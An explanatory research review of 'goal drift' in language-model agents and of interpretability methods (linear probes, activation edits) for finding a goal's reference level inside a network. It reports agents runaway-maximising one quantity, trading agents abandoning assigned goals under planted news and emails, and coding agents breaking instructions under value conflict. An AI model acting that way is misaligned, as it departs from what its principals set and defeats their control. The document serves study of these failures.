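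In one task, the model had to keep a bodily quantity near a target by deciding how much to eat at each step, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. It earned a point for each unit eaten. If the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models usually kept the quantity near the target, and none of the rare failures was a runaway.

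The problem appeared when there were two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. Both models sometimes drove one of them far above its target, often after a period of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second, which finished 227 units too high. In another run, the second quantity began to climb at about step 8. From step 31 the model added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. The quantity finished almost 11,000 units above its target. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

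Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to catalogue kinds of failure rather than rank models, so they published their logs but no overall failure rates. They say the models succeeded to the end in some runs and behaved sensibly for tens of steps in many others. The paper is therefore good evidence that such runaways happen, but it gives little idea of how often.

Judging by the logs, the reference level doesn't seem to have risen in either run. A model aiming for a higher level should still correct for chance, adding more after a random drop and less after a random rise. In steps 31 to 35 of the accelerating run, random changes moved the second quantity by −7, −2, +2, −3 and +2, but the model added 5 more each time than the time before. In the other run, the model seems to have been counting down, since its last ten additions were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Random changes happened to cancel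 what it added over the last six steps, which kept the second quantity between 227 and 232 units above its target and might make that look like a new stopping level.

The model also continued to regulate the first quantity. Near the end of the accelerating run, that quantity fell 6 units below its target and the model added exactly 6. So it could still correct an error, and it still used the original target for one of the two quantities.

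Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations:

- The model may continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions.
- It may fall back on maximising when it is uncertain.
- Training that simply adds different rewards together may have taught it to pursue one objective and neglect the rest.
- A long and repetitive task may shift its internal activity towards more erratic behaviour, which they compare, with some caution, to stress or boredom in people.

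None of these involves a target that rises. The first fits the two number sequences best, and it also fits a task in which the model harvested a crop that grew back. In that task, GPT-4o mini began harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation and was still doing so at the end of the run, when the stock was at its maximum and the model could have taken more. If this was the same habit, it led to too little consumption in the harvesting task and far too much in the other.

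In another task, neither objective had a target. The model could collect 10 units a step and divide them between two totals, with diminishing returns on each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total for the last 90 steps. By then, another 10 units in the second would have earned more than six times as much. A hint about balance in the instructions improved results but didn't prevent all such failures. This is a poor way to maximise, but we can't infer anything about a reference level from it, because the task didn't include one.

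Researchers could easily test whether the model was continuing a sequence by restarting the accelerating run after step 99, with its history intact and the second quantity set to 20,000 units above its target. If the model's reference level had risen to somewhere near 11,000, it would wait for the quantity to fall, but if it was continuing the sequence, it would add about 330. They could also clear the history and put both quantities back to 100. The weights didn't change during the run, so the model should then behave as it did at the start.

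### Agents that take up another goal

Researchers who study "goal drift" in language-model agents use the term for any departure from an assigned goal, whether or not a reference level has moved.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) ran a stock-trading simulation in which they told agents either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then used news articles and emails to argue for the other goal. The drift score is roughly how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent puts into stocks that suit its assigned goal, so a drop from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2. Four models had scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the scores significantly in every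 case.

In this simulation, profit and low emissions have no set level at which the agent should stop. The scores show agents changing direction, so they can't show a reference level moving.

A second experiment comes closer, because it gives the agent a goal it can finish. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, for example $5 billion, and then switch to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues wanted to look for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an agent adopts a means to an end, such as making money, as a permanent goal. An agent that kept buying profitable stocks after the fund reached that size might have raised its own threshold.

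Longer money-making phases led to more drift, but the models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for purchases stayed at zero across 240 runs, including those with a 64-step first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no unsuitable stocks after the switch, but after longer first phases it increasingly failed to sell the ones it already owned. This looks more like a failure to undo earlier choices than a raised threshold, because an agent still trying to enlarge the fund should also have kept buying profitable stocks.

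GPT-4o mini's purchases are harder to interpret. If its threshold had gone up, it should have switched to reducing emissions once the fund reached the new threshold. But the researchers decided in advance at which step the fund would reach the required size, and followed the agents for only ten more steps, so the experiment can't show whether a larger fund would have made GPT-4o mini switch.

Arike and colleagues also tried to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instructions can't be the main reason. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. They conclude that agents tend to match patterns in their context, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically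 significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

Later models drift much less in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the trading experiments. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over.

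In the copied-agent test, two copies with the same weights and instructions can behave differently just because one has read a record of somebody else's choices. A plenty copy that bought a lot of fuel might do so again because its history is full of large orders. Researchers should give some copies a history in which the extra fuel arrived without an order. If those copies stop buying at the same high level as the copies that ordered it, the model is probably responding to the fuel level it had. If they stop at 100, it is more likely to be repeating orders.

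Clear instructions matter too. In one version of the trading task, the instructions did not explicitly require the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini followed its goal imperfectly in that version, but consistently once the requirement was explicit. Similarly, a fuel agent that holds 130 units could reasonably be said to have followed an instruction to "keep 100 units". Researchers should tell the agent that a surplus counts as an error before they attribute the extra 30 units to drift.

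Menon and colleagues also changed the goal during a run by editing the original instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while a version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. If people lowered a fuel agent's target from 100 to 50 in this way and it continued to keep 100, they could mistake this for a ratchet. But the level it keeps would never have risen, and a copy given the new instructions without the history should stop at 50.

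Two other papers use the word "drift" for changes that can look like upward movement. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents broke instructions more often when the instructions went against values such as security and privacy than when they supported them. That asymmetry is between values, whereas a ratchet's is between upward and downward movement. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task. One of its examples is a checking agent that accepts only answers beyond doubt. The agent's standard might have risen as the answers improved, or it might have been too high from the start. Telling which would require giving the agent the same answer early and late in a run.

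### Rewards judged by comparison

There is better evidence that language models judge a reward by what they compare it with. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) ran four models through five gambling tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs. One task used four fixed pairs of slot machines, which paid about $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model repeatedly chose between the two machines in a pair and saw what both paid. Afterwards, it had to choose between machines from different pairs, without seeing any more results.

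A model that went by the amounts would choose the $21 machine over the $18 one. But the $18 machine had paid more than its original partner and the $21 machine had paid less, so a model that went only by those comparisons would choose the $18 one. Over all possible pairs of machines, a perfect player would pick the one with the better record against its original partner 62.5 percent of the time. The models did so 72 percent of the time, and 93 percent when the prompt pointed out how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner. The bias appeared in two of the five tasks with a neutral prompt and in four when the prompt included the comparisons.

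In the preprint of the study, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, describe the value of a reward as a mixture:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

Both values run from 0 to 1. The absolute value compares the reward with all rewards seen so far, and the relative value compares it only with the other machine in the same round. The best-fitting ω averaged 0.13 with the neutral prompt and 0.26 with comparisons. Even an ω of 0.13 can reverse a choice. If rewards range from $12 to $39, an $18 machine with an absolute value of 0.22 and a relative value of 1 totals 0.32, while a $21 machine with an absolute value of 0.33 and a relative value of 0 totals 0.29.

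The models also learned more from results that confirmed their earlier choices, which favours machines that usually won their pair. This may have caused part of the bias, but some remained after allowing for it. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), asking models to estimate the expected payoffs before they chose almost eliminated the bias.

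None of the five explanations for the fuel agent's rise fits these results, because the models had to win as much as possible, so they had no stopping level. But if a model judged its fuel store in the same relative way, 100 units might seem like less after a long period with 150, and the plenty copy would stop at a higher level than the steady one. A period at 50 should then make 100 seem like a lot again. This would be tracking. It would be a ratchet only if something else made the level follow gains more closely than losses.

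## How could upward drift be detected inside a network?

While an agent is still pumping, its behaviour alone doesn't show where it would stop, but researchers might find out by looking inside it. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes new activations from earlier ones. A reference level that changes from one situation to another should leave a trace in these numbers.

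Some part of the activations would have to meet four conditions to count as a reference level for fuel that drifts upward:

- **It is readable.** Researchers can work out from it where the agent will stop, before the agent gets there.
- **Its gap predicts effort.** The agent orders fuel while this level is above the network's own estimate of its store, and stops when the two match.
- **It controls the stopping point.** If researchers change the activations so that they stand for 130 instead of 100, the agent fills its store to 130.
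- **It rises after gains.** The level is higher after a period of plenty than after a steady one.

The most important condition is control of the stopping point, because a quantity that merely correlates with the reference level can meet the other three. Suppose the network also keeps a running average of its past stores. If the agent's reference level tracks what it has attained, the average and the level rise together. The average therefore predicts where the agent will stop and how much it will order, and it rises after a period of plenty. But if no later layer uses the average to decide on orders, changing it won't move the stopping point.

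### Reading the level and changing it

The simplest tool for reading activations is a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum:

estimated level = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers could tell copies of the agent to keep 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 units, and start each copy with a randomly chosen store. They would record h just before each copy's first order, and later note where that copy stopped. They would then choose the w and b that predict the stopping points with the smallest errors, and test the probe on new copies. The starting stores need to be random because if copies with high targets always started with full tanks, the probe might measure the amount in the tank instead of the target.

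The setpoints also have to vary, which is a difficulty with existing homeostatic agents. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the setpoint is part of the definition of reward. A network trained with only one setpoint could learn the right responses without representing that setpoint in its activations. Researchers would first have to train the network with several setpoints and a signal indicating which one applies.

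To change the level, they could take the average activations of copies that aim for 100 and of copies that aim for 130, and swap one for the other:

new activations = old activations − average at 100 + average at 130

They would repeat this edit at every step, because the network computes its activations afresh each time. The agent should then stop 30 units higher. An edit half as large should raise the stopping point by about 15, an edit toward 70 should lower it, and a change of the same size in a random direction should have little effect. This is a better test than setting the activations to zero, which might break the agent.

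Even a perfect result would not show which quantity the edit had changed. The agent acts on the gap between its reference level, r, and its estimate of its store, x, so an edit to the reference level, the estimate or the gap itself could make it stop 30 units higher.

| Quantity | Edit that raises the stopping point by 30 | What the quantity does as the store fills from 80 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated store, x | Lower it by 30 | Rises from 80 to 100 |
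| Reference level, r | Raise it by 30 | Stays at 100 |
| Gap, r − x | Raise it by 30 | Falls from 20 to 0 |

To know that they have found r, researchers also need to check that it stays put while the store fills.

### The width of a line

The closest thing to a reference level found so far in a language model is the width of a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters without stating the width. By the third line, the model put the breaks in the right places with high probability.

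The network represents all three quantities in the table: the number of characters in the line so far (x), the line width (r) and the number of characters remaining (r − x). A linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Certain attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier in the text, compare the count with the width and respond when the count is slightly lower. The network then combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write.

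In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more, including its space and full stop. Gurnee and colleagues changed whether the model broke the line by replacing the activations for 42 with those for other counts. Editing the number of characters remaining also worked. These edits changed x and the gap, while the evidence about the width itself comes mainly from probes and from how the attention heads use it.

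How the model computes the line width is still unknown. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might use the longest line so far or a moving average of recent lines. The first method would make the estimate a ratchet, while the second would let it track changes in either direction. A document with ten lines of 60 characters followed by ten of 40 could distinguish them, because the longest line would stay at 60 while the average fell toward 40.

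A line width is a property of a document, and the model isn't trying to accumulate characters. No published study seems to have located a goal's reference level in a trained network or tracked one during training.

The reference level r may be hard to find partly because a network need not store it separately. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they began with probes and edits alone, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe what may be another blend in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*. In several models, a pattern of activations makes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning. If it makes one turn however long the chain is, it represents the share completed. A fuel agent that represented its progress this way would be at 50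 percent whether it had 50 units out of 100 or 65 out of 130, so the signal wouldn't show that its target had risen.

### Changing a goal or changing a belief

Researchers have redirected trained agents by editing activations related to a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and picked out by eye 11 that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from a different maze. The network's most likely move at a fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place.

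Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer was often enough to send the network toward the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But the edit could have changed the network's representation of the cheese's location without changing its goal of reaching the cheese. In a fuel agent, the corresponding edit would change the gauge.

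The same doubt applies to edits that change how long a language model reasons. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) extracted a signal of how far a model had got in its reasoning and modified that signal. In some cases the model reached the same answer with as little as a sixth of the tokens (word fragments). That looks like an edit to x, since the model stops early because its estimate of its progress has been raised. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) instead adds a direction associated with fast thinking to the activations at every token. Adding the direction shortens the reasoning, and subtracting it makes the reasoning longer. This edit might change how much reasoning counts as enough, but it might equally change the model's style or its estimate of its progress.

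An edit can also fail even when the network uses the information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on a fully visible grid. A probe made of a small two-layer network correctly identified up to 76 percent of the squares from activations at one layer, and its predicted goal position was on average less than two squares off. A linear probe identified only 39 percent on the same grids, so linear probes can miss information that is present. More powerful probes, however, may compute an answer that the network never computes.

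But editing a single layer, at the positions where the researchers had read the activations, did not change the agent's actions. The actions changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the action. A failed edit to a fuel agent's reference level would therefore be weak evidence that the level was stored elsewhere, since the network might hold several copies of it.

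Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to ask whether the agent's mistakes came from wrong beliefs. On average, 58 percent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. The evidence for this is limited, because an inaccurate map makes some wrong moves right by chance, and overall the agent's moves fitted the decoded maps slightly less well than the real grids.

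### When the coding changes

To follow a level through training, researchers would repeat the reading and the edit at a series of checkpoints. Chaudhari did something similar in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, using a small network that learned to break lines at a fixed width. Early in training, removing the part of the activations that held the character count had no effect, but it did more and more damage as the representation took shape. Because the width never varied, the experiment could follow x but not r. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also examines how representations emerge during training, but it studies representations of planning concepts in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

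A probe that is accurate at one checkpoint can be wrong at the next, because training can change how the network represents a reference level without changing the level itself. Suppose a single activation represents the fuel agent's reference level, and a value of 50 stands for 100 units, so the probe doubles the activation to get the right answer. After more training, the activation is 65, but later layers have adjusted and treat 65 as 100 units. The old probe now gives 130, although the agent still stops at 100.

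Fine-tuning can change a network's codes. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares the character-count representation in Llama-3.1-8B before and after two kinds of fine-tuning, and the versions differ in how closely they match a helix. A code can also change within a single decision, while the weights stay the same. In the grid experiment, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 percent before the model reasoned to 60 percent afterwards, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from about 42 to 66 percent.

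Researchers can fix this by training a new probe at each checkpoint, but they could hide the drift they are looking for if they label each copy with the amount they told it to keep. If an agent now keeps 130 units when told to keep 100, its activations for 130 would be labeled 100, and the new probe would learn to output 100 for them. The label should be the level at which the copy actually stops when it has an accurate gauge, free fuel and a good pump.

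Repeating the edit provides a second check. In the example, adding 5 to the activation at first raises the stopping point by 10 units. After the code changes, the same 10-unit increase requires adding 6.5. If the reference level had risen to 130 under the old code, adding 5 would still be enough.

Researchers calibrate the probe by observing where copies stop, but they can then use it to read the target of a copy that can't reach that target, such as one whose pump can't outpace a leak. They can also read a target before the agent has acted on it.

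### A target or an expectation?

The hardest possibility to rule out is that the probe measures how much fuel the agent expects rather than how much it aims for. After a long period of plenty, both may rise together.

Researchers have so far mostly found expectations inside networks. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it chose left or right twice and then received a reward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of a standard learning algorithm playing the same game. When they set that feature to zero, the model earned less and the algorithm fitted its choices less well. Setting an unrelated feature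 to zero did not worsen the fit.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of expected success by training a probe to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. The probe needed less than 1 percent of the activations at a layer, which they call "value neurons". Setting the top 1 percent to zero in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75 percent to between 1 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of neurons at random made almost no difference. Zeroing the value neurons hardly changed factual recall in the layer where they tested it.

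Xu and colleagues describe this causal evidence as preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that simply have large activations. The value neurons' predictions are also only modestly accurate. They averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and the length of the question alone scored 0.62.

Neither signal is a reference level, and an estimate of value can fall when the reference level rises. For example, with 100 units in store, the squared-gap score is 0 if the reference level is 100 and −900 if it is 130.

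Researchers could separate the two by changing what the agent has reason to expect. Suppose a fuel agent has received free deliveries of 50 units a step, and its stopping level has risen from 100 to 130. The researchers then tell it that the deliveries will not recur.

| Event | Expected delivery | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Free deliveries for 200 steps | Rises to 50 | May rise |
| News that the deliveries have ended | Falls to 0 | Need not change |
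| News that deliveries will start tomorrow | Rises | Need not change |
| An instruction to keep 130 units instead of 100 | Doesn't change | Rises to 130 |

If the probe's reading drops as soon as the agent learns that the deliveries have ended, while the agent still fills its store to 130, the probe was measuring the expectation. For an agent that doesn't understand language, a light that had always come on with the last delivery could signal that they have ended.

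Edits give a sharper test, because raising an agent's target should increase its orders, while raising the delivery it expects should reduce them. Suppose an agent has 100 units, aims for 130 and expects a delivery of 20, so it orders 10. It should order 20 if researchers raise its target by 10, and nothing if they instead raise the expected delivery by 10.

These tests assume that the target doesn't depend on the expectation. If an agent aims for whatever it expects it can attain, news that the windfall is over will lower both the target and the expectation. In Gershman's scheme, the agent's estimate of a goal's value is the reference level, so the two can't be separated.

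A foraging experiment shows how easily the two can merge. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect rewards from two patches. Each patch yielded less the longer an agent stayed, and was restored when the agent entered the other one. The agents left about 10 steps sooner for each metre closer together the patches were. Given how fast the rewards decayed, the reward at which an agent would leave was about 1.8 times as high with patches 6 metres apart as with patches 12 metres apart.

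The reward at which an agent leaves a patch is higher when the environment is richer. The best rule for this task is to leave when the patch yields less than the average for the whole environment, and that average is an expectation. An agent could therefore follow the rule perfectly without wanting any more than before, even though its behavior looks like the result of a rising reference level.

Wispinski and colleagues also looked inside one trained agent. One unit's activity rose while the agent was in a patch, and it rose further before the agent left when the patches were farther apart. They interpret this as a larger gap between a baseline and a threshold for leaving. However, activity that rises at a steady rate rises further during a longer stay, whatever ends the stay. They didn't edit the unit, so it isn't clear whether its activity determines when the agent leaves or only tracks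 elapsed time.
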